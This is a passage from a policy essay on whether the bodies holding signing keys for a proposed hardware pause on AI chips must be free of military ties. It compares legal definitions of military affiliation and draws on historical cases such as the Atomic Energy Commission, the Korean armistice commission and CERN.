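Critics of the pause say that a body without an army can't enforce it. In an exchange reported by Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, a user called Buterin's plan naive without military enforcement, which the user thought would never happen. Buterin agreed that the task was daunting but argued that hardware makes it less so. He said that the important decisions come before the dangerous period, and that a government that wanted to defect would need months of preparation to manufacture new chips, instead of secretly flipping a few switches.

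The argument for a civilian key holder is convincing for chips that contain the lock, because those chips stop if the civilian body does nothing. It is less convincing for states that refuse to join. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that even if other states could reliably detect a violation, they could not enforce a pause on an unwilling government that was sufficiently large and powerful. It also doubts that the United States, China, Russia and others would trust each other enough to stop.

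That objection applies to every version of the scheme. Giving all three keys to bodies backed by armies would help only if those armies were prepared to attack a nuclear power over its data centres. Force matters more directly for protecting the key holder itself. A government could send police to the building where a civilian body keeps its secret key and demand a signature, and the body would have nobody to defend it.

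The argument that the military has more relevant expertise is harder to dismiss. Armed forces and intelligence agencies have satellites, spies and people with security clearances, and some of the evidence about dangerous AI may be available only to them. In June 2026, a US executive order told federal agencies to develop a classified process for deciding which AI models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government confidential access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other partners. The Internet Governance Project, which describes the order, sees it as part of a militarization of AI, which the group finds more worrying than runaway machines. If the test results are secret, a non-military key holder may have to decide whether to stop the world's AI chips without seeing those results.

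The 3-of-3 rule weakens this objection, because a military-affiliated body that finds evidence of danger can stop the chips without persuading the civilians. But if it finds the evidence and keeps signing, the non-military body needs its own sources. Baker and colleagues describe six ways to verify an AI agreement, only one of which relies on national intelligence agencies. The others are security features in the chips, devices that monitor the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, programmes for whistleblowers, and interviews with staff. A civilian body could use all five if it had the legal right to, although Baker and colleagues warn that the technical ones still need substantial research.

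### Rival militaries as an alternative check

Another way to guard against military misuse is to give keys to bodies tied to opposing militaries and let them watch each other. Arms control offers encouraging precedents. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles. Each side sent inspectors to the other's bases, and the American inspectors belonged to a Defense Department agency. The two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991. Rivals have the skills to catch each other cheating, and a stronger motive than any civilian inspector. Baker and colleagues also cite arms control history as evidence that extreme shared dangers can make even rival powers cooperate.

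But the missile treaty had already settled what each side would destroy, so the inspectors only had to check that it happened. Key holders would have to decide when to stop, and a rival's decision is likely to depend on who is winning. A pause helps the country that is behind in AI and hurts the one that is ahead, whether or not anything is wrong. If the trailing country used its veto to slow the leader, the leader would soon want to leave the scheme. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, partly to prevent this sort of abuse, but a rule that lets one body halt the chips removes that safeguard.

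Rivals may also both want to continue, because each believes it is about to win or suspects the other of hiding chips that need no signatures. Both would then sign, however well they watched each other, leaving only the non-military body to refuse.

How much the condition adds therefore depends on who holds the other two keys. Two bodies tied to allied militaries would tend to sign at the same times and for the same reasons, so a non-military body would be the only real check on them. If they were tied to rival militaries, one of them would more often refuse even without the condition, though frequently for the wrong reason.

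## What counts as military and what counts as affiliated

Applying the non-military condition requires deciding which organizations are military and which ties to them count as affiliation. A key holder is far more likely to be a maritime agency with a coast guard grant, or a standards institute with two engineers on loan from a gendarmerie (a police force with military status), than an army. Whether the condition excludes such a body depends partly on whether coast guards and gendarmeries are military, and the usual definitions disagree about both.

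### Four tests for a military organization

The laws of war define armed forces by command. The main text is Article 43 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. *Armed forces*, a reference entry by the International Committee of the Red Cross, defines a warring party's armed forces as all organized armed units under a command responsible to that party for their conduct. The units must also have an internal disciplinary system that enforces the laws of war. An armed police force can qualify, but Article 43 requires a government that brings one into its armed forces to notify the other side.

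Another test is legal status, meaning whether national law calls an organization an armed force. One can also treat an organization as military if its parent ministry is the defence ministry.

The remaining test is whether an organisation's costs count as military spending. SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute that publishes widely used figures on military spending, notes that no definition of it has general agreement worldwide, and gives its own on its *Frequently asked questions* page. It counts the armed forces, defence ministries, other agencies engaged in defence projects, and military space activities, but not civil defence or veterans' benefits. It includes paramilitary forces, such as gendarmeries and coast guards, only when it judges them "trained, equipped and available for military operations".

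The US Coast Guard rescues sailors, breaks ice and chases smugglers, but the U.S. Code's *Establishment and Duties* chapter defines it as a military service "at all times". The same chapter lists seven primary duties, and only the last, staying ready to help defend the country, is mainly military. The Coast Guard belongs to the Department of Homeland Security but can move to the Navy in wartime or whenever the president directs. Harper (2026) reports in *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* that it is also pursuing Maven, military software that US forces used in the Iran war.

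The US Public Health Service Commissioned Corps has several thousand doctors, nurses, engineers and other health workers who wear naval-style uniforms and hold naval ranks. They carry no weapons and belong to the Department of Health and Human Services. Under US law, the corps is a "uniformed service" but not an armed force. The president can make it a military service by executive order during a war or a defence emergency. Harry Truman did so in 1945, and the corps kept that status until 1952.

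France's National Gendarmerie has about 100,000 members and polices the countryside and small towns. French law makes it an armed force. When France joined Additional Protocol I in 2001, it notified the other parties that its armed forces permanently include the Gendarmerie. Since 2009, however, the Gendarmerie has belonged to the interior ministry.

| Test | US Coast Guard | US Public Health Service corps | French Gendarmerie |
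|---|---|---|---|
| Command | Military | Not military | Military |
| Legal status | Military | Not military, unless the president declares it so | Military |
| Parent ministry | Not military, unless it moves to the Navy | Not military | Not military |
| Budget (SIPRI's rule) | Military, if available for military operations | Not military | Military, if available for military operations |

Unlike the other tests, the parent ministry test classifies all three organizations as non-military in peacetime. It is also the easiest to manipulate, because a government can move a force to another ministry without changing what the force does.

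Designers should still consider an organization's ministry and budget when deciding whether it counts as military. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, is military by ministry and budget but not by command or legal status, since it commands no troops and is not an armed service. It funds a lot of computing research, and a DARPA grant is one of the likelier military ties for a technically capable key holder.

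NATO has a more demanding version of the budget test, which produces a fraction instead of a yes or no. Its members may count spending on police or coast guards only in proportion to the forces that have military training and equipment, can operate under direct military authority, and could realistically deploy abroad in support of a military force. Governments still have some discretion over what they count. According to Start Magazine, an Italian outlet that criticizes the practice as inconsistent, Italy has reclassified part of the cost of its Carabinieri (a gendarmerie), financial police and coast guard as military spending. NATO's members have promised to spend 5% of GDP on defence and security by 2035, so they have an incentive to call borderline forces military. A government that wanted a friendly agency to hold a key would have the opposite incentive, and might describe its coast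 guard as a rescue service.

For the non-military condition, the safest rule is to treat an organization as military if it meets any of the four tests. This will sometimes be too broad, but this does little harm, because a key holder that has to refuse a coast guard's grant can usually find the money elsewhere. A rule that is too narrow could let a military influence the key through a force outside the defense ministry.

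### Civilian, neutral and independent bodies

"Civilian", "neutral" and "independent" do not mean the same as "non-military", and a treaty that used one of them instead could admit bodies that the condition should exclude.

A body can be civilian, neutral or independent and still have military ties. A civilian is someone outside the armed forces. The US Secretary of Defense is a civilian who runs the country's military, so a civilian body can have very close military ties. Neutrality means taking no side in a conflict, and a neutral country such as Switzerland can have a conscript army. An independent body takes no instructions from outside, but it may still work for a military. The RAND Corporation, for example, is a private non-profit organization with its own board, and much of its research is for the US armed forces. A national health ministry has almost no military ties, but it isn't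 independent, because the cabinet can tell it what to do.

The argument for the condition was that a body dependent on a military has an interest in keeping that military's chips running. This is an argument for requiring independence from militaries. The term "non-military-affiliated" expresses that requirement fairly well, but "civilian" and "neutral" do not.

The Korean armistice of 27 July 1953 relied on neutral nations to check that neither side brought in extra troops or better weapons. It created the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission for this purpose and required the commission's four members to be senior officers. It defined neutral nations as those "whose combatant forces have not participated in the hostilities in Korea". The United Nations Command, which led the forces fighting for the South, nominated Sweden and Switzerland, and the North Korean and Chinese commanders nominated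 Poland and Czechoslovakia.

This definition was easy to check because everybody knew whose troops had fought, but it had little to do with impartiality. Poland and Czechoslovakia met it, as Switzerland did, even though they were communist allies of the Soviet Union, which had armed the North.

The commission had twenty inspection teams, ten of them mobile and ten at ports of entry, five on each side of the line. Each team drew half its officers from Sweden and Switzerland and half from Poland and Czechoslovakia, so either pair could block an inspection. The Swedes and Swiss complained that the North restricted the teams and that their Polish and Czechoslovak colleagues went along with it. The United Nations Command came to see the arrangement as lopsided, since the teams in the South had much better access. South Korean crowds demonstrated against the commission in 1955. The Command expelled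 the teams from the South in 1956 and announced in 1957 that it would no longer observe the ban on new weapons. American nuclear weapons arrived a few months later. North Korea forced out the Czech delegation in 1993 and the Polish one in 1995. Swedish and Swiss officers still serve at the border but have very little to inspect.

All four delegations were military, and they divided according to the governments that had sent them, so the division should not be blamed on the members being officers. This is a single case, and enemies chose the members, but it suggests that who gives a body its instructions matters more than whether its staff are military.

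When the commission split two against two, no inspection took place and the weapons build-up continued. Under the 3-of-3 rule, a split would instead stop the chips.

### Kinds of tie

A military can influence another organization by owning it, controlling its decisions, funding it, trading with it or lending it staff. It may also have some influence through its former members. These ties differ a lot in strength.

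Ownership is the easiest to measure. The US Commerce Department's Affiliates Rule extends export restrictions to any foreign company in which parties on certain US restricted lists together own at least 50%. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends the rule until 10 January 2027. Kharon, a company that sells compliance data, explains how the rule applies along a chain of companies. If one listed party owns 35% of company C and another owns 15%, C is restricted. If C then owns 50% of company D, D is restricted too, although the listed parties' economic share of D is only 25%. If D in turn owned 50% of another company, that company would also be restricted, although the listed parties' share of it would be only 12.5%.

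A company in which listed parties own 49% is not automatically restricted, even if they run it, because the rule covers ownership and not control. But it treats a significant minority stake as a warning sign that calls for further checks.

Ownership tests would be of little use in the chip scheme, because most international bodies have member states instead of shareholders. Control is more relevant, and includes the power to appoint or dismiss a body's leaders, give them instructions, or veto its budget. If defence ministries send most of the delegates to a governing board, they control the body even if it receives no defence money.

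Funding is harder to judge, because percentages can mislead. A defence ministry that provides only 4% of a body's budget could have a great deal of influence if that 4% pays for the entire office that holds the key. The ministry's influence also depends on how quickly the body could replace the money.

A key holder that sells services to an army depends on it as a customer, much as it would depend on a funder. Buying from an army's supplier creates a far weaker tie, and a ban on such purchases would be unworkable. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle won shares of a large Pentagon cloud contract in 2022, so a key holder under such a ban could hardly rent a server from a major American company. However, the company that maintains the signing equipment should not be a military supplier, because a military customer could pressure it into tampering with the equipment.

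Secondment creates a stronger tie than one would expect from the number of people seconded, because the government remains their employer. An officer on loan for two years knows that the armed forces will decide the officer's next posting and promotion and can order a return at any time. Organizations can also lend staff to a military. The US Public Health Service corps, which isn't military in peacetime by any of the four tests, assigns officers to provide the Coast Guard's medical care. Those officers come under military law while they serve with the Coast Guard, so the corps would be military-affiliated on most readings.

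Past service is the weakest tie on its own, because a retired officer no longer takes the military's orders.

### Two American legal definitions

US law has two definitions that designers could borrow from, both written with foreign rivals in mind. One is based on an organization's ties, and the other mainly on what it does.

Section 1260H of the US defence act for 2021 requires the Defense Department to publish a list of "Chinese military companies", which several companies have challenged in court. The original text, as quoted by the legal news site JD Supra, covered companies "directly or indirectly owned, controlled, or beneficially owned by" the Chinese armed forces or another organization under the Communist Party's Central Military Commission, as well as companies acting as their agents. It did not yet include affiliation among these ties. It also covered "military-civil fusion" contributors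 to China's defence industry. Lawfare, a national security publication, notes that the definition excludes natural persons.

A 1998 law used the words "affiliated with" but didn't define them. In *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021), heard in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the government relied on dictionary definitions to argue that two bodies could be affiliated if they had a common purpose, shared characteristics or a close association. The judge rejected this and held that an affiliate is a company that another effectively controls, or one under common ownership or control with others. The Defense Department's own regulations used the word in much the same way. The judge also worried that the government's definition would make the law broader than Congress intended.

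In December 2024, Congress added "affiliated with" to Section 1260H and defined it as "in close formal or informal association", which is close to the version that the judge had rejected. The new text appears in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026). "Affiliated with" therefore meant roughly "under the control of" in 2021 and now means something much looser. A treaty that required a "non-military-affiliated" key holder without defining the term could end up with either meaning.

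The 2024 amendment also lengthened the list of organizations to which a tie counts. It now includes police, border control and the Ministry of State Security. It also includes two civilian bodies, the industry ministry and the agency that supervises state-owned companies. The Defense Department listed the software company Qihoo 360 partly because of an affiliation with the industry ministry, according to a copy of its company list at the University of Southern California.

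Judges have narrowed the new wording a little. One held that ownership requires some degree of control, and that merely possessing shares is not enough. In the 2026 case, the judge doubted that "indirect" affiliation exists, because the words "directly or indirectly" seem to apply only to ownership and control. The judge did not decide how close a "close" association must be, and left the Defense Department to answer that first.

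The second definition comes from US export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* requires exporters to have a licence to send certain goods to a "military end user" from China, Russia or five other countries. The term covers the armed services (including the coast guard), the national guard, the national police and most government intelligence organizations. It also covers "any person or entity whose actions or functions are intended to support" a military end use. Military end uses include building a product into a weapon and anything that contributes to a weapon's operation, repair, development or production.

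An army-owned dairy and a private workshop that repairs tank engines show how the two approaches differ. The dairy has the kind of owner that Section 1260H describes, but selling milk doesn't support a weapon, so it probably isn't a military end user. The workshop is plainly a military end user, but it would satisfy Section 1260H only if its repair contract amounted to a close association with the army. Both would have to be Chinese, and Section 1260H also requires some business in the United States. In practice the categories overlap. Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H “Chinese Military Companies” List* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, reports that the export authorities have treated a company's presence on an earlier Defense Department list as a red flag that exporters should investigate.

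Section 1260H is the better starting point for a key holder because the concern is whether a military can influence the key holder's decisions, which it could do even if the key holder supports no weapons. The export definition would be a useful addition for contracts, since it would distinguish a body that helps maintain missiles from one that sells weather forecasts to an army. Both texts would need changes. "Close" needs a measurable meaning, and the references to China would have to be extended to every military, including those of the states that write the treaty.

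Neither law is a good model for who should apply the definition. The Defense Department compiles the Section 1260H list and has a seat on the committee that lists military end users. A defence ministry can reasonably help identify a rival's military companies, but it shouldn't have a say in whether a key holder is free of military ties.

### Serving, reserve and former officers

A key holder's charter would also need rules for individuals. US law, for example, requires former officers to wait a set number of years after leaving active duty before becoming Secretary of Defense. Congress set the wait at ten years in 1947 and cut it to seven in 2008. In 2021 it restored the ten-year wait for former generals and admirals and kept seven years for lower ranks.

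Congress has waived the rule every time a president has asked: for George Marshall in 1950, James Mattis in 2017 and Lloyd Austin in 2021. Mattis had been retired for less than four years and Austin for less than five. When Congress granted the 1950 waiver, it declared that it did not intend to approve further appointments of military men, and it granted no others until 2017.

The rule is meant to protect civilian control of the armed forces, which is a somewhat different aim from keeping them away from a key. A charter could still use the same device, but the record suggests it would fail when members facing an emergency waived it for a retired general whom everybody trusted. The charter could leave out the power to waive, or require the agreement of all member states, including rivals of the general's country.

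Another gap in the American rule is that it applies only to former officers of the regular forces. Pete Hegseth had been an officer in the Army National Guard, which is a reserve force, so he needed no waiver to become secretary of defense in January 2025.

Because of conscription, a ban on reservists as key holders would mostly select people by nationality and sex. Most Finnish men do military service and then stay in the reserve until at least the age of 50, so the ban would exclude most Finnish men of working age. It would exclude few Finnish women, who serve only if they volunteer. The effect would be similar in Switzerland, and in Israel the ban would also exclude many women.

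Ignoring reserve service altogether would be too lenient. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives directly into its reserve as lieutenant colonels, in a new unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir; Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer of Meta; Kevin Weil, then the chief product officer of OpenAI; and Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI who was advising another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. They were to advise the army for about 120 hours a year and keep their civilian careers.

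All four executives legally became reservists, like a Finnish accountant who last trained at the age of 20. The accountant's service was compulsory and unrelated to computing, whereas the executives volunteered to help an army adopt the kind of technology that the chip scheme would restrict. If one of them sat on a key holder's board, an adviser to the army would take part in the board's decisions about whether to sign.

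A better test for individuals is whether a military can currently give them orders, pay them or affect their careers. Serving and seconded officers fail this test, and so do the members of Detachment 201. Retired officers pass, though a waiting period for senior ones would be sensible, since they may hope for work with a defence contractor. A military pension doesn't disqualify retired officers if they have earned it and the government can't withdraw it, because it then gives the military no influence over them. Conscript reservists are a problem mainly because their government could call them up in a crisis, when the signing decision would matter most. The key holder could require a written exemption from mobilization. Finland already lets employers reserve essential staff in this way.

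### One body under three definitions

Suppose an international institute for chip security has 200 employees and an annual budget of $50 million. A defence ministry gives it $1 million a year, or 2% of the budget, to study how to make chips resistant to tampering. Two army officers work there on two-year secondments; one tests chips, and the other sits on the five-member panel that votes each week on whether to sign. No military owns the institute or appoints its leaders.

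Under a strict definition, a body is affiliated if it has any current tie of ownership, control, funding, contract or staff to any organization that meets one of the four tests. Ordinary purchases do not count as ties.

A middle definition counts only ties that could plausibly change the decision to sign. For example, it might disqualify a body if militaries control it or provide more than 5% of its budget, or if anyone under military orders takes part in the decision or can access the secret key.

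Under the loose definition, which comes from the Xiaomi case, a body is affiliated with a military only if the military effectively controls it or the two are under common ownership or control.

| Tie | Strict | Middle | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence grant, 2% of the budget | Disqualifies | Allowed | Allowed |
| Officer in the laboratory | Disqualifies | Allowed, if kept away from the key | Allowed |
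| Officer on the signing panel | Disqualifies | Disqualifies | Allowed |
| Result | Affiliated | Affiliated until the panel member leaves | Not affiliated |

The loose definition is nearly useless here, because the institute would still pass if militaries provided 49% of its budget and filled two of the five panel seats, as long as they fell short of control. Even one seat is significant, although the two officers make up just 1% of the staff. If the other four panel members vote independently and are each equally likely to vote either way, they split two against two in 6 cases out of 16, so the officer on the panel would cast the deciding vote 37.5% of the time.

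The strict definition covers all of these ties and is the simplest to apply, because nobody has to judge how much influence a grant brings. The institute could comply by giving up 2% of its income and sending two people home. Complying would be harder for other bodies, such as one that depended on a military laboratory to test its chips, which might have to give up either that expertise or its eligibility.

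The wording of Section 1260H, with "any military" in place of the Chinese organizations, doesn't settle the case. Money and staff from an army could count as a "close formal or informal association", but a lawyer could also argue that 2% of a budget isn't close. Under the export definition, the result would depend on the purpose of the grant. The institute is a military end user if the research is meant to protect chips in missiles, but probably not if it is meant to protect chips in data centres.

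The middle definition fits the purpose of the condition best, but it needs careful drafting. The 5% limit has to apply to all militaries together, as the Affiliates Rule adds up the shares of different listed owners. Otherwise ten armies could each give 4.9% and provide nearly half the budget. The limit should also apply separately to the office that holds the key, because $1 million could be most of its budget. The officer in the laboratory may be a greater danger than the one on the panel, who can only cast a vote that colleagues know about. An engineer with access to the signing equipment might be able to copy the key, and the army could then supply the institute's signature whatever the panel decided.

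## Civilian agencies that also do military work

Many civilian agencies with the expertise to hold a key do far more military work than an institute with one defence grant. The US Department of Energy, for example, funds much of the country's physics research and also designs its nuclear warheads.

Defence work should disqualify a body if it gives the body a reason to keep military chips running, or gives a military power over the people who sign. The Energy Department fails on the first ground. Since the United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, the department's laboratories have relied heavily on computer simulation to check that the country's warheads still work. El Capitan, a supercomputer at the Livermore laboratory in California, does this work with more than 40,000 AMD chips of a type that companies also use for AI. If those chips had the lock, the department could not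 refuse to sign without stopping its own weapons simulations. A space agency that gives an army weather images would lose much less by refusing.

### Who could serve on the Atomic Energy Commission

Americans argued over a similar question in 1945 and 1946, when Congress had to decide who would control the atomic bomb. The Army backed the May-Johnson bill and helped draft it (The President and the Bomb, *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*). The bill proposed a part-time board with a full-time administrator and deputy. Serving officers could have filled any of these posts, according to *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), 1978).

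Scientists who had worked on the bomb campaigned against the bill. After the House allowed only one day of hearings, Leo Szilard and others went to Washington and won a second day, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. President Truman had urged Congress to support the bill, but he changed his mind. In February 1946 he wrote to Senator Brien McMahon, the sponsor of a rival bill, that the commission should be "composed exclusively of civilians". He added that this should not exclude former military personnel (Truman Library, 1946). Time reported that the House still wanted one military representative on the commission but backed down when the Senate refused.

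The final law, the U.S. Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, created an Atomic Energy Commission of five members. It does not expressly require commissioners to be civilians, but it forbids them to have any other "business, vocation, or employment", which has much the same effect because serving as an officer is employment. One of the first five commissioners, Lewis Strauss, had been a rear admiral in the Naval Reserve.

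The Act also gave the armed forces two official roles. The director of the Commission's Division of Military Application had to be a member of the armed forces, and an officer who took the job kept his military rank and pay. The War and Navy departments appointed a Military Liaison Committee, which had no vote, but the Commission had to consult it on every matter that the committee considered relevant to military applications. If the committee objected to a decision, it could appeal to the Secretary of War or the Secretary of the Navy, who could take the dispute to the president. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, had opposed McMahon's bill partly because it gave the military little presence and put the weapons in civilian custody.

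A key holder could safely copy the liaison committee, and might benefit from doing so, since armed forces may have secret evidence about dangerous AI. It should not copy the officer's role if the officer's division would run the signing equipment. The right of appeal is also a problem, because it sent disputes between civilians and the military to the commander in chief of the armed forces.

### How the Commission lost custody of the weapons

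The Commission took custody of all American atomic weapons at the start of 1947, and the armed forces soon asked for them back. The chairman of the liaison committee argued in November that the services could be ready to use the bombs only if they had "actual custody of the completed weapons". Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, replied that the weapons were too complicated for the military to maintain. General Kenneth Nichols argued that the people who would use a bomb in battle needed practice handling, assembling and repairing it. Truman decided in 1948 to leave custody with the civilians.

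The Act allowed the president to deliver weapons to the armed forces, and Truman and his successors used this power to transfer custody in stages. In 1950 Truman sent the military some non-nuclear parts. In 1951 he sent a few nuclear components to Guam, and Eisenhower sent more to the military in 1953.

In 1955 Eisenhower ordered that weapons of more than 600 kilotons stay in the Commission's custody even at military bases. The Commission therefore stationed civilian custodians at bomber bases and on ships. This proved impractical at sea, and from the autumn of 1956 the ships' commanding officers served as the Commission's custodians, which kept the hydrogen bombs on board legally in civilian custody.

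Eisenhower ended that arrangement in 1959 by giving the military custody of every weapon already at its bases and on its ships, about 82% of the stockpile. A White House paper attached to *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15* (1961) puts the Commission's remaining share at under 10% by fiscal year 1961. Five years later, the Commission was due to hold at most 1,800 weapons, or about 6%, which it kept at eight Defense Department sites. Glenn Seaborg, the Commission's chairman, proposed giving these up too, which would eliminate 36 jobs and save $293,000 a year. President Johnson agreed in February 1967. Nitze and Seaborg confirm in *FY 1969–70 Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* that the Commission then passed new warheads to the Defense Department as it finished them.

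The rule about who could serve kept the military from getting a seat on the Commission, but it didn't stop the military from getting custody of the weapons. Strauss, the former rear admiral, resisted part of the transfer. As chairman in December 1954, he recommended that the Commission keep custody of weapons at military bases, although it soon gave way on all but the thermonuclear ones. This is some evidence that past service ties a commissioner only weakly to the military.

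The need for speed put the most pressure on civilian custody of nuclear weapons. By the 1960s, the time available to decide on a launch had fallen from hours to minutes, and officials thought that separate civilian custody would weaken the deterrent. Weekly signatures for chips should create less pressure, because nobody needs a new one within minutes. But armed forces could still ask what would happen if an enemy destroyed the key holder. The nuclear planners' answer, which Eisenhower approved in 1956, was to transfer the whole stockpile to the military automatically in an emergency. The equivalent for chips would be a sealed stock of signatures for future weeks, kept at a military base. The key holder could not then halt the chips until the stock ran out, so its charter should forbid signing in advance.

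Something like the 1956 arrangement for custodians could also happen again. A civilian key holder might store its signing equipment at a military base because the base had better guards, and later make the base commander responsible for it, all while the board remained entirely civilian.

### Energy agencies that build weapons

The Atomic Energy Commission's weapons work passed to the Department of Energy in the 1970s. Congress gave the department $49.1 billion for the 2026 fiscal year, according to the Department of Energy's *Budget in Brief* (2026). The 2026 figures are the latest enacted ones, since the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still releasing its funding bills for 2027 in mid-November. The military share depends on what one counts:

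| What counts as military | 2026, enacted | 2027, requested |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons activities | 41% | 51% |
| Everything at the nuclear weapons agency | 52% | 61% |
| All spending in the defence category | 69% | 77% |

The nuclear weapons agency also builds reactors for the Navy and works to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The defence category also includes $7.4 billion for cleaning up old weapons sites, spending that gives the armed forces little influence over anyone. These totals leave out $3.9 billion that the weapons agency received under a separate law in 2025.

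The weapons share is far above the middle definition's 5% limit on money from militaries, but the limit would probably not apply because Congress funds the weapons work directly rather than through the Pentagon. The limit has to cover spending for military purposes, regardless of who provides the money.

The Congressional Research Service describes the department's weapons agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration, as "semiautonomous", but its administrator reports to the energy secretary, who also runs the civilian programmes. The department has another conflict of interest, even apart from its weapons work, because it requested $1.2 billion for 2027 to support AI supercomputers at its Argonne and Oak Ridge laboratories, and a soft pause would stop those machines too.

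The Energy Department is a national agency, so it could not be one of the three international bodies in Buterin's proposal. Its experts could still work for one, and its officials could represent the United States on that body's board. The same is true of similar agencies in France, Russia and China.

France's atomic energy commission, the CEA, does civilian research on energy, computing and physics. Its directorate for military applications designs the country's warheads. The civilian and military sides work largely at different sites but report to the same head.

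Rosatom, a Russian state corporation, builds nuclear power stations abroad, including in Turkey and Bangladesh, and runs Russia's nuclear weapons complex. Its civilian business can also serve military ends. After Russian troops seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in 2022, Rosatom set up a company to operate it.

The China Atomic Energy Authority represents China in dealings with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its main military tie is through its leadership. For several years from 2018, Zhang Kejian headed both the authority and SASTIND, the state regulator of the defence industry. An official holding both posts could hardly decide on the authority's behalf to stop the world's AI chips without considering the effect on the defence industry. Checking the authority's budget for military spending would not reveal this conflict of interest.

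### CERN and the German civil clauses

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has excluded military work since its founding in 1954. Under its convention, it "shall have no concern with work for military requirements". The French text, which is perhaps clearer, commits CERN to refrain from any activity for military purposes. The convention also requires CERN to publish its results or make them generally available, which would make secret defence work difficult.

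CERN also applies the rule to its partners. John Ellis, a physicist at King's College London, gives two examples in a collection by Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues (2025), *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities*. In one, talks with a foreign research group broke down after its members revealed that they worked on military lasers. In the other, CERN checked an institute that wanted to collaborate, found that it worked on ballistic missiles and ended the discussion. But CERN accepts some institutes that do military research, provided that a fence separates the military groups from the civilian ones and only the civilians work with CERN.

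The rule is harder to apply to individuals. About 12,000 outside researchers from more than 100 countries work on CERN projects, and Ellis concedes that monitoring whether they all respect CERN's peaceful mission is hard. A key holder would have an easier task, because few people need access to a signing key.

CERN excludes military work but has still been drawn into international conflicts. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, its council decided to let cooperation agreements with Russian and Belarusian institutes expire in 2024. Russia would have reason to doubt the neutrality of a key holder with the same member states, even if it was plainly non-military.

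More than 70 German universities and research institutions have a "civil clause", a commitment to work only for civilian and peaceful purposes. The Allies imposed the first at the Technical University of Berlin in 1946 because its predecessor had worked on the V-2 rocket. Most later clauses are voluntary, and governments can override them. In 2024, for example, Bavaria passed a law that bans civil clauses and pushes its universities to cooperate with the army. The German constitution may also limit these clauses, since it protects researchers' freedom to choose their subjects.

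The guiding principles of DESY, a large physics laboratory in Hamburg, commit its research to peaceful goals. In June 2024 its directors opened a discussion on whether to continue excluding military research, and opponents started a petition. Alexander Glazov, a physicist there, warns that military work would drive away foreign partners. One foreign partner, Russia, paid about 27% of the construction costs of the European XFEL, an X-ray laser that DESY operates. Glazov also warns that military research could make a laboratory in the middle of a city a target in wartime.

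Altmann and colleagues' collection argues against military research at civilian institutions, so its account is somewhat one-sided. The German government argues that closer cooperation would benefit both civilian and military research at a time when Europe faces a more dangerous Russia. That argument is serious, and may well be the better one for a physics laboratory. Either way, DESY's principles gave partners a weak assurance, because its own directors could reopen the question of military work whenever circumstances changed. By contrast, amending CERN's convention requires the consent of every member state.

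### "Peaceful purposes" at ESA and NASA

The European Space Agency's 1975 convention commits it to cooperation "for exclusively peaceful purposes". This phrase could rule out all military work or only aggressive work. Under the second reading, the agency could build a satellite that helps an army watch for an invasion.

ESA has adopted the second reading. It concluded in a position paper in the early 2000s that the convention did not prevent it from running defence programmes. In November 2025, ministers from its member states met in Bremen and committed a record sum of about €22 billion to the agency, including more than €1 billion for European Resilience from Space. This programme covers observation, navigation and communications for civilian and military users. The member states treated security and defence work as consistent with the convention as long as it was non-aggressive, and they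 did not amend the text.

CERN's wording is harder to reinterpret in this way. People can disagree about whether a reconnaissance satellite is peaceful, but a satellite built at an army's request meets a military requirement. A key holder's charter should therefore refer to military work directly. An institution committed only to "peaceful purposes" could accept a contract to protect an army's AI chips by arguing that the army was defending its country.

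NASA has also worked with the armed forces throughout its existence. The 1958 law that created it declared that American activities in space should be devoted to peaceful purposes, and left weapons and military operations to the Defense Department. But the space shuttle carried secret military payloads, and many astronauts have been serving officers on loan from the military.

On 28 August 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that listed NASA among agencies that have "as a primary function intelligence, counterintelligence, investigative, or national security work". This wording doesn't specify which of the four types of work applies to NASA. The White House's explanation mentioned satellites, communications and propulsion systems critical to national security.

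The order was meant to end collective bargaining with the staff's unions, which US labour law allows a president to do at such agencies. It also listed the National Weather Service. NASA's work was much the same after the order, so the order is poor evidence that NASA had become more military. If a treaty relied on governments' own labels, a president could disqualify a key holder with an order about trade unions, or qualify one by changing its official description.

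### Budget ceilings, internal walls and charter bans

A key holder could try to protect itself with a ceiling on the military share of its budget, an internal wall between its civilian and military work, or a ban on military work in its charter. Applied to the cases above, these remedies would have had very different effects:

| Failure | Budget ceiling | Internal wall | Charter ban |
|---|---|---|---|
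| The Atomic Energy Commission lost custody | Would not have prevented it | Would have stopped officers from serving as custodians | Would have prevented it only if the ban covered transfers of custody |
| Weapons work dominates the Energy Department | Would have prevented it | Would not have prevented it | Would have prevented it |
| One official headed China's atomic authority and its defence-industry regulator | Would not have prevented it | Would have prevented it if the wall applied to leaders | Would have prevented it only if the ban covered leaders' other jobs |
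| DESY's directors reconsidered military research | Would have limited the amount | Would have limited who took part | Would have prevented it if the directors could not change the ban |
| ESA took on defence programmes | Would have limited the amount | Would have limited who took part | Would have prevented it if the ban referred to military work |

None of them would have stopped the president from relabelling NASA. The only defence against that is to give no weight to the label.

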